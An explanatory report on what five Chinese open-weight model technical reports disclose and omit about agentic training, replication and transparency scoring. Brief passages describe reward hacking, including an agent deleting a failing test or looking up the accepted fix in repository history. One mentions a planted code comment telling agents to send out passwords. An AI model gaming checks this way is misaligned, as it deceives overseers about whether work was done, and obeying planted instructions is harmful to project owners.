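# What Chinese open-model technical reports disclose and omit about agentic training

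## The five reports and the steps of agentic training

Agentic training prepares a language model to complete tasks over many steps by calling tools, such as a web search, a database query or a terminal command, and reading their results. Since late 2024, several Chinese laboratories have released large open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, along with technical reports on how they built them. Five of these reports, on DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, are the main public accounts of how the laboratories trained the models that outside researchers now build on. Those researchers rely heavily on the reports because they can learn very little from the parameters about the data and scoring that shaped them. An open-weight release doesn't have to include data or training code, and the laboratories have mostly kept both private for these five models.

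### The models and what they were for

The first of the five reports, DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (December 2024), describes a general-purpose model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token (a word or a piece of a word). The model uses a design called mixture of experts, in which a routing component sends each token through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. DeepSeek reports 2.788 million GPU hours for the whole training run. Only 5,000 of those hours, under 0.2 per cent, went to post-training, the stage in which a model would learn to act as an agent, which leaves little compute for practising long tasks.

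DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025. It starts from the same base model as V3, so it is the same size, but it is designed for reasoning and writes out long working before it answers a question in mathematics, science or competitive programming. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) lists tool use among the model's limitations, since it cannot call a search engine or a calculator. The paper adds that the developers did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because checking each attempt took too long. They expected to fix the tool problem in the next version, saying that a training environment for tools is "not hard to build".

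Understanding how DeepSeek's V3 or R1 was trained requires reading both reports. V3's post-training used distillation (training one model on another's outputs) from an R1-series model before R1 was released. R1's training started from the V3 base model and reused part of V3's fine-tuning data.

Alibaba's Qwen Team released Qwen3 in April 2025 as a family of eight models, from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. The largest has 22 billion active parameters. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) emphasizes that a single model can either reason at length or answer at once. The abstract lists agent tasks among the model's strengths, along with mathematics and code, but the post-training it went through, as outlined in the report, starts with reasoning and covers other abilities only in a late, general round. In its emphasis on agent tasks, Qwen3 falls somewhere between the DeepSeek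 models and the two released that summer.

Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 were designed to be agents. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025, with 1.04 trillion parameters (32 billion active). The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) is subtitled "Open Agentic Intelligence". The team gave the model half as many attention heads as DeepSeek-V3 because extra heads add a lot of computation on the long inputs that agents build up. Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University released GLM-4.5 in the same month, with 355 billion parameters (32 billion active), along with a smaller model, GLM-4.5-Air, with 106 billion. The GLM-4.5 Team's *GLM-4.5* (2025) lists agentic, reasoning and coding ability as the three targets.

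The Kimi Team published measurements on SWE-bench Verified that show the difference in purpose. This benchmark consists of real bug reports from GitHub, a code-sharing site, and a model solves an item if its change makes the project's tests pass. The team ran several models on it twice, once writing a single patch without being able to test it and once using a terminal and an editor.

| Model | Single patch, no tools | With terminal and editor |
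|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 51.8% | 65.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025 update) | 36.6% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, long reasoning off | 39.4% | 34.4% |

Tools raised K2's score by fourteen points and V3's by about two, but lowered Qwen3's. The numbers come from K2's developers, who also turned off Qwen3's reasoning mode to match K2, so the exact gaps may be unreliable. The pattern is still what one would expect if models that are good at programming can't use tools well until they are trained to.

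### One bug, from base model to agent

That training is easiest to follow on a single task. Suppose a user of an open-source calendar library reports that it crashes on 29 February. The project's repository holds the code, the user's report and a suite of tests, which are small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. A model's developers want the model to find and fix the fault without help.

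They start from a **base model**, which has been pre-trained to predict the next token in a body of text. Pre-training used 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3, 15.5 trillion for Kimi K2, 23 trillion for GLM-4.5 and about 36 trillion for Qwen3. A base model has been trained on a lot of code and discussion of code, but if it is given the bug report, it only continues the text. It might produce a second user's complaint or a plausible but untested patch.

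The line between a base model and its later training is less sharp than the term "base model" suggests. The GLM-4.5 Team added a "mid-training" phase that trained the model on bug reports joined to the code changes that resolved them, and later on large numbers of machine-written records of agents at work. GLM-4.5 had therefore been trained on examples of agent behaviour before post-training began. Something similar may have happened to V3 by accident. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that some web pages in V3's pre-training data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have gained abilities from them indirectly.

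Training after the base model is called **post-training**, and it usually starts with **supervised fine-tuning**, or SFT. The developers collect examples of the behaviour they want and train the model to reproduce them token by token. For a chatbot, an example is a question with a good answer, while for an agent it is a **trajectory**, the full record of one attempt at a task. In the calendar case, the agent might list the files, open the one that handles dates, run the tests, read the error, change a line, run the tests again, and report that they pass. The trajectory contains the model's outputs, including tool calls, and every result that came back.

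A model only emits text, so its tool calls are carried out by an **agent framework**, the software around the model. The framework gives the model a description of the tools, the instructions and the history so far, then executes the calls the model writes. The model also has to learn the format of this exchange, and small choices in it matter. Developers commonly have models write tool calls in a data format called JSON, in which quotation marks and line breaks inside a string need special escape characters, and a patch contains many of both. The GLM-4.5 Team designed a format that uses tags instead, so that the model can write code as it would appear in a file, and found no loss in the accuracy of its calls.

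The K2 and GLM-4.5 teams needed far more trajectories than people could write by hand, so they had existing models attempt the tasks and kept the successful attempts. Some attempts ran in a **sandbox**, an isolated machine or container where the agent's code is executed. The calendar bug needs a sandbox because only real tests can show whether the crash is gone. For tools that are hard to connect at scale, such as an airline's booking system, the Kimi Team used a **tool simulator**, usually a language model, which makes up plausible replies in place of real ones.

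DeepSeek's researchers argue that fine-tuning on human answers can hold a model back, because people tend to leave out the checking and backtracking behind their answers. They trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, with no fine-tuning, and its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its writing was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, so they fine-tuned R1 itself on some examples first. The GLM-4.5 Team treats SFT as a "cold start" that supplies basic chat, reasoning and tool use before the next stage improves on them. SFT seems hard to avoid for an agent, because the next stage needs occasional successes to learn from, and a model that has never produced a well-formed tool call will not solve the calendar bug by luck.

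The next stage is **reinforcement learning**, or RL. The model makes its own attempts, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the better-scored ones more likely. The attempts take place in an **environment**, which consists of a task, the tools, the state the tools change, and a check of success. For the calendar bug, the environment is a copy of the repository from before the repair, with the user's report as the task and the tests as the check. The Kimi Team built such environments from GitHub bug reports and proposed code changes, on a system that could run more than 10,000 sandboxes at once.

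The score is the **reward**. According to a simplified account in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, a correct solution earned 1 and anything else 0 in R1's training on mathematics and code. If the model tries the calendar bug eight times and the tests pass three times, the average reward is 3/8, or 0.375. Training makes the successful attempts more likely because they scored 0.625 above the average, and the failures less likely because they scored 0.375 below it. DeepSeek and Moonshot both use methods that compare attempts at the same task in roughly this way. The model therefore learns nothing from a task it always or never solves, because no attempt differs from the average. The Kimi Team accordingly chose moderately difficult mathematics, science and logic problems for its RL.

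A passing test suite is a **verifiable reward**, a score that a rule or program can compute. Much agent work can't be scored this way. For example, if the user also wants a clear explanation of what went wrong, the developers need an **LLM judge**, a language model that decides whether the output is good enough, and often a **rubric**, a written list of criteria for the judge to apply. As training goes on, the model may find ways to get high scores from the judge without doing the job well, which DeepSeek's researchers call reward hacking. Tests are harder to exploit, though an agent that can edit files might delete a failing test.

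Agents are also slow to train. A program can check a mathematical answer instantly, but an attempt to fix a bug may take dozens of steps and end with a long run of tests, during which expensive processors can sit idle. This slowness kept DeepSeek from doing much RL on software engineering for R1. The Kimi Team partly avoided the problem by running many attempts in parallel and pausing the longest ones until the next round of training.

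**Safety post-training** is meant to make the model refuse harmful requests and resist manipulation. Developers mix it into SFT and RL rather than running it as a separate stage. For R1, DeepSeek trained a reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. The Kimi Team started from hand-written prompts on subjects such as violence, fraud and discrimination, and had one model rework them into trickier attacks on another. An agent in a code repository faces further risks. A user may ask it to hide a back door in the calendar library, or a stranger may plant instructions in a code comment for any agent that reads it to send out the project's passwords.

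### What each developer released

| | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 | Kimi K2 | GLM-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | December 2024 | January 2025 | April 2025 | July 2025 | July 2025 |
| Parameters (active) | 671B (37B) | 671B (37B) | 0.6B to 235B (22B in the largest) | 1.04T (32B) | 355B (32B) |
| Base weights | Yes | Same base as V3 | Not for the largest model | Yes | Yes |
| Post-trained weights | Yes | Yes, plus smaller distilled models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
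| Training code | No | No | No | One component | RL framework |
| Full training data | No | No | No | No | No |
| Licence | DeepSeek's own model licence | MIT | Apache 2.0 | Modified MIT | MIT |

The licences place few restrictions on researchers. MIT and Apache 2.0 are standard software licences that permit changes and commercial use, and Moonshot's modification only requires very large commercial users to display the model's name. Training code is scarcer, though Moonshot published the program that transfers updated parameters from the training part of its RL system to the part that generates attempts, and Zhipu published its RL framework.

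The Qwen Team writes in its abstract that "all Qwen3 models are publicly accessible", but the Kimi Team notes in *Kimi K2* that the base weights of the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 were never released. The Kimi Team therefore compares its own base model with an older Qwen base that has 72 billion parameters. The Qwen Team reports that the unreleased base beats DeepSeek's on 14 of 15 benchmarks, but nobody outside the team can rerun that comparison without the weights.

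The missing base model also prevents some experiments. Anyone can download the finished Qwen3-235B and train it further, but it already carries the effects of Alibaba's post-training, so researchers can't use it to learn what a different recipe would have produced from the same base. A small base model is a poor substitute. When DeepSeek's researchers first tried RL on base models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, they saw no meaningful improvement on their mathematics test until they moved to models of 32 billion parameters or more. They recommend that others who want to test RL from scratch start with a large enough base model, which is possible only if someone publishes one.

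### Revisions and successors

Two of the five reports have changed since their first release. DeepSeek submitted its R1 report for peer review at *Nature*, which published it in September 2025. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the team responded to reviewers' comments by describing the model in less human terms and clarifying technical details, including the kinds of training data and the model's safety. Lewis Tunstall, a reviewer and an engineer at the model-sharing company Hugging Face, told the magazine that it is very hard to judge whether such systems pose risks, unless sharing most of this process is the norm.

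The journal version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), has a long supplement on training details, and the second version of the preprint includes similar material. Some of it must have been added after the original preprint, because the safety tests include Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released a month after R1. Complaints from early 2025 about what DeepSeek left out of the R1 report may therefore no longer hold. The following sections cite the preprint's second version for R1, the second version of the Kimi K2 report, dated 3 February 2026, and the technical reports that accompanied the models for V3, Qwen3 and GLM-4.5.

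None of the five models is its developer's newest as of late 2026. DeepSeek merged its general and reasoning lines during 2025 and released DeepSeek-V3.2 with a technical report that December. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 with a report in January 2026, and Zhipu did the same for GLM-5 in February. All three developers have since released newer models. Alibaba introduced Qwen3.5 in February 2026 with a blog post but no full report. Some releases between the five models and these later ones also had no full report at launch, including GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, a version of K2 that reasons at length between tool calls.

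## What counts as disclosure and what counts as replication

Even a full technical report may cover one step of training in detail and give the next a single phrase, so comparing the five reports requires grading each component separately, on four levels. A developer **names** a component by mentioning that it exists, **describes** it by explaining how it works, **specifies** it by giving the values someone else would need to rebuild it, and **releases** it by publishing the component itself.

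*Kimi K2* contains examples of all four. The Kimi Team names "internal QA extraction pipelines" as one source of its mathematics and science questions but doesn't describe them. It describes its tool simulator, which updates a stored state after every call and makes some calls fail or only partly succeed. It specifies QK-Clip, a step that keeps certain values inside the model from growing until training becomes unstable. The paper prints the algorithm line by line and gives its threshold of 100. The team has also released the model's weights.

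### Precise numbers for the wrong quantity

Numbers can make a component look better disclosed than it is. The Kimi Team reports "over 10,000 concurrent sandbox instances", which measures capacity. To repeat the training, a reader needs to know how many different tasks the model was trained on, but the team writes only that it collected "a vast amount" of proposed code changes and bug reports from GitHub.

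The sandbox capacity puts almost no limit on how many different tasks the team used. If the model made eight attempts at each task, 10,000 sandboxes would hold 1,250 tasks at a time. The team could have run the same 1,250 tasks for weeks or brought in new ones every hour, which would produce very different training sets. The team specifies its sandbox capacity but only describes its task collection, without giving the number of tasks.

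An equation can mislead in the same way. The Kimi Team uses τ for both the QK-Clip threshold and an unrelated setting that controls how strongly RL keeps the model close to its previous version. Where the team presents the RL equation, it states only that τ is greater than zero, so a reader can copy the equation exactly and still have to search for a value that works.

### Three kinds of silence

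If a report doesn't describe a step, the developer may have skipped it, done it without reporting it, or described it in another paper. The last case is the easiest to spot because the report cites the other paper. The Kimi Team, for example, refers readers to its report on an earlier model, Kimi K1.5, for the basis of its RL algorithm, the technique for pausing long attempts and most of its pre-training data processing. The earlier report may not supply all the missing details, because "most" implies that some of the processing differs from K1.5's, and a reader can't tell which part.

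Developers seldom list the steps they decided against, so readers usually can't tell whether a step was skipped or just not reported. DeepSeek's researchers were unusually clear when they wrote that they had done little RL on software engineering for R1. Qwen3 is more typical. The Qwen Team mentions that people checked answers when the model generating them kept failing, but a group that follows the Qwen3 recipe has to guess whether people annotated anything else. Because Alibaba doesn't clarify this, the *Alibaba Transparency Report*, part of a scoring project at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gives no credit for the disclosure.

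The same project has some evidence on what an omission can mean. In 2023 its researchers scored companies from public documents alone, and in 2024 they asked the companies to submit reports. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), companies then published new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 items. Several clarified that they used no human labour to create training data, so at least on that point, their earlier omission had meant that there was nothing to report.

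If a report omits a filtering step that the developer used, an outside group whose replication falls short may wrongly conclude that the published method doesn't work. If the developer used no such step, the group may still suspect that one was omitted and spend months looking for it.

### What a replication is trying to show

People use "replication" for at least three aims. The most literal is to rerun the same training and get nearly the same model. The developer would have to release everything used in the training, including the starting weights, data, environments, code, settings, and any models used as judges or tool simulators. Even then, the copy would differ somewhat because the model's actions during RL are partly random.

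A more modest aim is to reach a similar score by the described method. Builders can substitute their own data and tasks, so a good description with the main settings may be enough. They also need to know how the developer measured the score. K2's 65.8 per cent on SWE-bench Verified comes from one attempt per bug. The Kimi Team also reports 71.6 per cent, for which it made several attempts and picked the best with "an internal verifier". Nobody else can repeat that selection without the verifier. On Terminal Bench, which tests command-line work, K2 scored 30 per cent in Moonshot's in-house agent framework and 25 per cent in another framework, Terminus. An outside model that scores 26 per cent could therefore count as a success or a failure, depending on the framework.

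The most scientifically interesting aim of replication is to test whether a claimed cause produced the gain, which requires a comparison where only that cause changes. The Kimi Team ran one on its pre-training data, using an early version of K2 and SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The model scored 23.8 per cent after ten passes over the original text, 27.4 per cent after ten passes over a single rewrite, and 28.9 per cent after one pass over each of ten different rewrites. An outside group with a reasonable base model and some encyclopedia articles could check whether varied wording has this effect. The team also claims "significant improvements" from its synthetic tool-use data but gives no comparison alongside the claim, so an outsider doesn't know what size of gain to look for.

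| Aim | Information needed | What the group can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the same training | All data, environments, code, settings, starting weights and helper models | Almost nothing |
| Reach a similar score by the described method | A description with the main settings, a comparable starting model, the evaluation set-up | The original data and code |
| Test a claimed cause | A starting model without that cause, an exact account of the cause, the developer's own comparison | The rest of the recipe, and often the full scale |

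### Inheriting training that nobody disclosed

Groups that can't afford to start from a base model may begin with post-trained weights, such as Qwen3-235B's, which already reflect the developer's own training. Suppose a group fine-tunes the post-trained K2 on 1,000 bug repairs like the calendar one, and its score rises from 65.8 to 68 per cent. The repairs added about two points to a model that Moonshot had already trained on an unknown number of similar tasks, and Moonshot may even have used some of the same repositories. The experiment can't show how much those 1,000 repairs would improve a base model.

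Distillation creates the same problem in models that look independent. If the group uses K2 to generate the trajectories and trains a small base model to imitate them, the small model learns behaviour that came from Moonshot's environments and rewards. The group can publish all its data and code and still be unable to explain where the model's ability came from.

Base weights reduce the problem but may not remove it. A group starting from GLM-4.5's "base" weights would need to know whether they date from before or after the mid-training on agent records.

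### When an omission matters

Some missing details hardly affect a replication. To identify them, it helps to ask whether an outsider can recover the detail from the weights, what resources it would take to rebuild, and how sensitive the result is to it.

Researchers can read a model's structure from its weights. Anyone who downloaded K2 could have counted its 384 experts and 64 attention heads even if the Kimi Team hadn't reported them. The weights contain no readable record of the number of training tasks, the rule for discarding bad trajectories or the instructions to an LLM judge. Researchers can generate new trajectories with the model, but these show what it learned to do, not what it was trained on.

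Rebuilding takes both computing and labour. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* puts the computing for R1's stages, including the experimental R1-Zero, at about 147,000 GPU hours. This is about 5 per cent of what DeepSeek reports for V3, so a group that starts from V3's base weights avoids most of the computing. GPU hours leave out the engineers' time, which may be the larger share of the effort for agents. A group can find a missing learning rate with some trial runs, but it has to reassemble a missing collection of repositories with working tests one repository at a time.

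Sensitivity is harder to judge from outside. The Kimi Team found that doubling the number of attention heads lowered the model's prediction error by only 0.5 to 1.2 per cent, so a wrong guess about that number would make little difference. The choice of agent framework, however, changed K2's Terminal Bench score by five points. For most omitted details, nobody except the developer has run the comparison. Wan and colleagues cite research in which seemingly minor implementation details greatly affected evaluation results, so we can't assume that a developer left something out because it was unimportant.

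The tests can be applied together to τ, which K2's report doesn't disclose. The weights don't reveal it, but a group could search for a good value on a smaller model with modest compute. The omission would matter a lot only if the best value changed with scale and the result depended on getting it right.

### How existing yardsticks treat these developers

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most detailed outside assessment of DeepSeek's and Alibaba's disclosures. Its latest edition, from December 2025, awards one point for each of 100 items on how a company builds a model, what the model is like and how people use it. Two researchers scored every item separately, agreed on 89.4 per cent and settled the rest by discussion. Each company had a week to respond to its draft scores.

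Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba submitted a report, so the researchers assembled one for each from public documents, while an AI agent searched in parallel for anything they had missed. For Alibaba, the researchers found more than the agent on 16 items, and the agent found more on another 16, which suggests that a score of zero may sometimes mean the information was scattered rather than undisclosed. Zhipu didn't answer the researchers' invitation, and Moonshot isn't among the 13 companies scored, so the Index has no results for GLM-4.5 or Kimi K2.

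Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives DeepSeek 32 points for R1 and Alibaba 26 for Qwen3, against an average of 41. IBM came first with 95, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14 each. The five companies that release weights scored higher on average than the eight that don't, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for much of that lead, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta all finished in the bottom half.

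The items on training data show where the two Chinese companies lost points.

| Item | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sources and purpose of synthetic data | Yes | Yes |
| Amount of data | Yes | Yes |
| Methods of processing data, and their purpose | Yes | No |
| Techniques used to carry out the processing | No | No |
| Ways of acquiring data | No | No |
| Main public datasets | No | No |
| Main sources of new human-made data | No | No |

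On data processing, DeepSeek earned points for stating that it filters out material such as hate speech and spam, but none for how the filters work. The standard for synthetic data is lower, and Alibaba met it by naming the models that wrote the data and what each was for. Those details would be of limited use to someone who wanted to produce similar data.

Post-training gets less attention. DeepSeek earned points for listing its training stages and explaining the objective of each, and other items cover the abilities and safety measures a company worked on in post-training. None of the 100 items separately covers environments, the number of RL tasks or the reward. A developer could therefore score well on the Index while withholding most of what an agent builder needs, so the totals are weak evidence of disclosure about agentic training.

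The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, set a stricter standard in its Open Source AI Definition, published in October 2024. It requires developers to provide the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, including settings, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system". This requirement is close to the aim of reaching a similar score by the described method. None of the five models qualifies without complete training code, however permissive its licence.

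The definition requires lists of all public training data and all training data that others can obtain from third parties. The Index uses these two conditions to score whether outsiders could replicate the data, and DeepSeek scored zero on that item. Such lists would be less useful for replicating the training of an agent, which produces much of its training data by acting in environments. A list of GitHub repositories doesn't explain how the developers got each project running or which tests they kept. The definition also requires complete code, which would cover much of this and may matter more than the lists for agentic training.

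Other schemes can rate a release as partly open. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025) describes the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which has three grades of openness. The European Open Source AI Index assesses each part of a release separately. Its entry for QwQ-32B, the Alibaba model that generated candidate answers for Qwen3's training, lists sparse source code and some examples for supervised fine-tuning.

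### Reasons for withholding details

None of the four developers seems to have publicly explained why it withholds the rest of its training details. Some companies that declined to take part in the Transparency Index did give reasons, which Wan and colleagues report without naming the companies. One said it didn't regard itself as an AI developer, another that it was too busy to prepare a report, and a third that this kind of transparency was inappropriate for a company that sells to businesses. But the three highest-scoring companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which weakens the third company's reason.

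The law is a more serious obstacle to sharing training data. The Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information* argues that a developer who distributes a large dataset across borders has to deal with privacy law, copyright, patents and trade secrets, among other things, so the Initiative asks for information about the data rather than the data itself. Critics summarized in Techzine's *Open-source definition of AI is here, but data remains point of discussion* respond that without public data, people can't fully reproduce a model, and transparency and security suffer. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* replies that requiring full data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche of models trained only on open data. The dispute continued after the definition came out. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining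 openness* (2024) welcomes the definition but calls its data-sharing requirements contentious.

The legal argument is strongest for text that developers collect from the web and books, and it explains much less of what the reports omit about agentic training. Privacy and copyright law don't obviously prevent a developer from publishing a task count, a value for τ or the instructions it wrote for its own judge. Even for GitHub tasks, a developer could list the repositories and exact versions it used without copying any code.

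Commercial advantage is a more likely motive for those omissions, since working environments take a lot of labour to build and releasing them would save competitors that work. Wan and colleagues suggest that large American developers want to avoid very low scores but have little incentive to be highly transparent, and the same may be true in China. Competition doesn't explain every gap, however. The Index's researchers took R1's hardware and training time from the supplement that came with peer review, so some details probably stay out of a report only because nobody with influence over the developer has asked for them.

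## Environments in which the agents were trained

An environment consists of a task, tools, state and a check of success. The state takes the most work to manage. For the crash in the calendar library, it includes every file and installed package that the agent can alter. The developer must be able to restore all of them, because each attempt has to start from the same broken code.

An environment differs from a list of questions and answers because its state changes as the model acts. *GLM-4.5* describes training the model to use tools both with and without an environment. In "step-wise" training, the GLM-4.5 Team marked the correct tool call for every step of a task, showed the model the correct history up to some step, and rewarded it for producing the next call. A wrong call did not affect later steps, because each example started from a correct history. The team considered this too limited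 for complex tasks and added "end-to-end" training, in which the model carries out the whole task and works with the results of its own calls. Only end-to-end training lets a model practise recovering from its mistakes, but it is much harder to set up because it needs a working environment.

### DeepSeek's models and Qwen3

The reasoning part of R1's RL covered mathematics, logic and competition programming. For programming problems, *DeepSeek-R1* states that a compiler can run the model's finished program against prepared test cases. The model writes one long answer and gets a score, but it has no tools and never sees the test results.

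DeepSeek's researchers said they did little RL on software engineering because checking answers was slow. In R1-Zero's training, each round of generation produced 8,192 answers, and the whole run had about 650 rounds. If every answer were a bug repair whose tests took five minutes, testing one round would take 683 hours, or about four weeks, on one machine. It would take only about five minutes on the 10,000 simultaneous sandboxes that Moonshot reported the following summer. A lack of infrastructure was probably a large part of DeepSeek's obstacle.

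DeepSeek-V3, with its 5,000 GPU hours of post-training, had even less room for agent practice.

Alibaba trained Qwen3 in agent environments during the last of its four post-training stages. This stage covered more than 20 kinds of task and aimed to improve five areas, including agent ability. The Qwen3 Technical Report describes the agent training in two sentences. The Qwen Team trained the model to call tools through set interfaces and let it complete exchanges of many turns, with feedback from real tool execution rather than invented replies. The report doesn't identify the tools, the tasks or the software that ran them.

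The same team described its reasoning RL far more precisely, giving four criteria for choosing problems and the final number of problems, 3,995. The agent passage is therefore unlikely to be short merely because the team dislikes detail. Agent training may have been a small part of the work, or Alibaba may have considered it more sensitive.

Qwen3's test results are consistent with modest agent training. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests calls to user-defined functions, the largest Qwen3 model scored 68.0 with long reasoning off, against 57.6 for DeepSeek-V3. But in Moonshot's tests on SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3 scored lower with a terminal and an editor than without them. Apparently a model can learn to write correct function calls without learning to work through a repository.

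Only the two largest Qwen3 models, with 235 billion and 32 billion parameters, went through this stage as part of the full four-stage training. The Qwen Team trained the other six by distillation from those two, using about a tenth of the GPU hours. The smaller models therefore learned their tool use from a larger one, but the team doesn't say whether the distillation included any multi-turn tool use.

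### GitHub tasks for Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5

Moonshot and Zhipu both built software environments from GitHub and describe them in almost the same words. They collected issues (bug reports and feature requests) and pull requests (proposed code changes), then used them to make prompts with "executable unit tests". This material is useful because a good pull request already comes with a task, a starting state and tests to check the repair.

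The Kimi Team ran its environments on Kubernetes, a widely used system that starts containers across many machines and replaces the ones that fail. The GLM-4.5 Team isolated each task's environment with Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. The team calls its sandbox "hardened" and says it can grow by adding machines, but does not state its capacity. Isolation matters because an agent that is still learning may delete files or fill a disk, and thousands of other attempts may be running on the same hardware.

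Moonshot connected its environments to the training program through an interface modelled on OpenAI Gym, a 2016 toolkit that gave RL researchers a standard way to plug in any environment. In Gym, the training program can reset an environment, or send it an action and get back the new situation and a reward. Such an interface lets engineers add a new kind of task without rewriting the training program. Moonshot moved the heaviest environments into separate services so that it could expand them independently. *Kimi K2* also says that the team hopes to add "more diverse interactive environments" in future, which suggests that the team considered the range in 2025 too narrow.

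The same sandboxes ran K2's competition programming problems. The Kimi Team cites two public collections, OpenCoder and KodCode, as sources of problems with programs to check the answers. It added synthetic problems and improved the checks with human-written tests from its own pre-training data. Researchers can download the two collections, but not the synthetic problems or the added tests. The team cites no public collection for the GitHub tasks, so outsiders can recover less of that data.

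*Kimi K2* also leaves unclear how many of the model's other skills came from practice in an environment. According to the abstract, the model improved in RL "through interactions with real and synthetic environments". The RL section covers mathematics, science, logic, instruction following, factual accuracy, programming and safety, but the only agent environment it describes is the software one. The tool simulator appears under supervised fine-tuning, as a way to produce examples for the model to imitate. K2 also scores well on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop, an airline and a telecoms company, but a reader can't tell whether the model practised such work in RL or only imitated successful records of it. The difference matters to outside groups because collecting records once takes far fewer resources than running a simulator throughout RL.

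### Web search and connected tools in GLM-4.5

Zhipu trained GLM-4.5 in a wider range of environments than the other developers describe. It trained the model to search the web as well as repair software. The search training required questions that a single search wouldn't answer, and *GLM-4.5* describes two ways of making them.

One automatic method of writing questions uses a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things. A program might follow the links from a novelist to her birthplace, then to the river that runs through it, then to the engineer who first bridged the river. It could then generate the question "Who first bridged the river that runs through the novelist's birthplace?" The developer knows the answer in advance, but the agent has to find each link before it can look for the next.

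In the other method, people helped extract facts from several web pages and obscure some of the details. "A museum that opened in Leeds in 1987", for instance, might become "a museum that opened in a northern English city in the late 1980s". The agent can no longer search for the exact phrase, so it has to collect candidates and rule them out. If the details are too vague, several museums may fit, and the check will reject a correct answer. The team doesn't explain how it made sure only one answer remained.

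The GLM-4.5 report also omits other details of the search environment, including the knowledge graph, the search engine, the number of questions, and whether the agent searched the live web or a stored copy. Training on the live web is hard to repeat because pages change or disappear, so a question that once had a findable answer may no longer have one. A stored copy would avoid this. The report shows that GLM-4.5's accuracy on BrowseComp, a test of hard web research, rose smoothly as the model was allowed more interaction with the web, but it doesn't give the limit on turns during training.

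For general tool use, the team generated tasks from MCP servers. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting tools to language models. An MCP server is a program that provides a list of tools, such as "create an event" or "list events", and describes what each one does and what information it needs. Any agent framework that follows the standard can pass these tools to a model. This is convenient for building environments because a language model can read the list and invent tasks that combine several tools. But a server supplies only the tools and, in some cases, the state. Someone still has to fill the calendar with events, write a check for whether the task was completed, and restore everything after each attempt.

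The Kimi Team also collected MCP tools, but it used their specifications to create synthetic data. A list of MCP tools in a technical report therefore doesn't show that a model used the tools themselves.

GLM-4.5 was also trained on public datasets that come with runnable environments. The team names only one of these, AgentGym, and doesn't say how much of the training used it. Because others can obtain AgentGym, this is the closest any of the five reports comes to releasing an agent environment. In some other tasks, a language model played the user and revealed the necessary details gradually during a conversation.

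The GLM-4.5 Team reports that training on web search and software repair also improved general tool use and command-line work. If this holds, a small group could build environments for only those two tasks and expect some benefit on others. But the team publishes no figures for the effect, and GLM-4.5 was also trained on general tool use, so readers can't tell from its final scores how much carried over.

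### One pull request, from description to training task

The Kimi Team describes its software environments in three sentences. A researcher who wanted to turn a pull request that fixed a calendar crash into a training task would need details that those sentences leave out.

She first has to choose the starting state. The library kept changing while the author worked on the fix, so the code just before the author began differs from the code just before the project accepted the change. She then has to get her chosen version running. If the project didn't record the exact versions of the packages it depends on, today's versions may break it for reasons unrelated to the bug, and she will have to work out which versions were current at the time. If the library reads the computer's clock, the crash happens only on 29 February, so she also has to set the sandbox's clock to that date.

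Next she removes the repair from the pull request and keeps the new tests as the check. She runs them on the code before and after the repair. If no test fails before and passes after, the tests don't detect the bug. If the pull request has no new tests, she can discard the task or have a language model write some. Moonshot doesn't mention either choice for its GitHub tasks.

Some tests also fail at random, for example because they depend on timing. Suppose a test fails one time in ten regardless of the code, and the agent makes eight attempts that all repair the bug. The chance that at least one of them fails the test is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57 per cent. If exactly one fails, the average reward is 0.875, and training makes that correct repair less likely because it scored 0.875 below the average. Researchers can catch most such tests by running the suite many times on the repaired code, but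 each extra run adds to the compute needed for every candidate task. The strictness of Moonshot's filtering would affect both the size of its training set and the quality of the reward, but the team does not state a rule.

How to word the task is another open choice. The Kimi Team refers to "user prompts/issues", which could mean that it used the original issue reports, rewrote them, or did some of each. Original reports are realistic but vary in detail, so one may contain only an error message while another names the faulty line. Some pull requests have no report, so somebody has to write one, and a model that has seen the fix may reveal it in the prompt.

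The repair can leak in other ways. A full copy of the repository contains its later history, so an agent with a terminal can look up the accepted change. An agent with internet access could also install the newest version of the library and copy the corrected file. Researchers can delete the later history and cut off the network, but some projects need the network to install packages or run their tests.

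Someone building a training environment also has to decide which tools to provide, how many steps and how much time to allow, whether the agent may see the tests, and whether the task is worth using. For mathematics, science and logic, the Kimi Team had the fine-tuned model try each problem several times and kept those of moderate difficulty. The team doesn't say whether it did the same for GitHub tasks, where each trial would have taken far longer.

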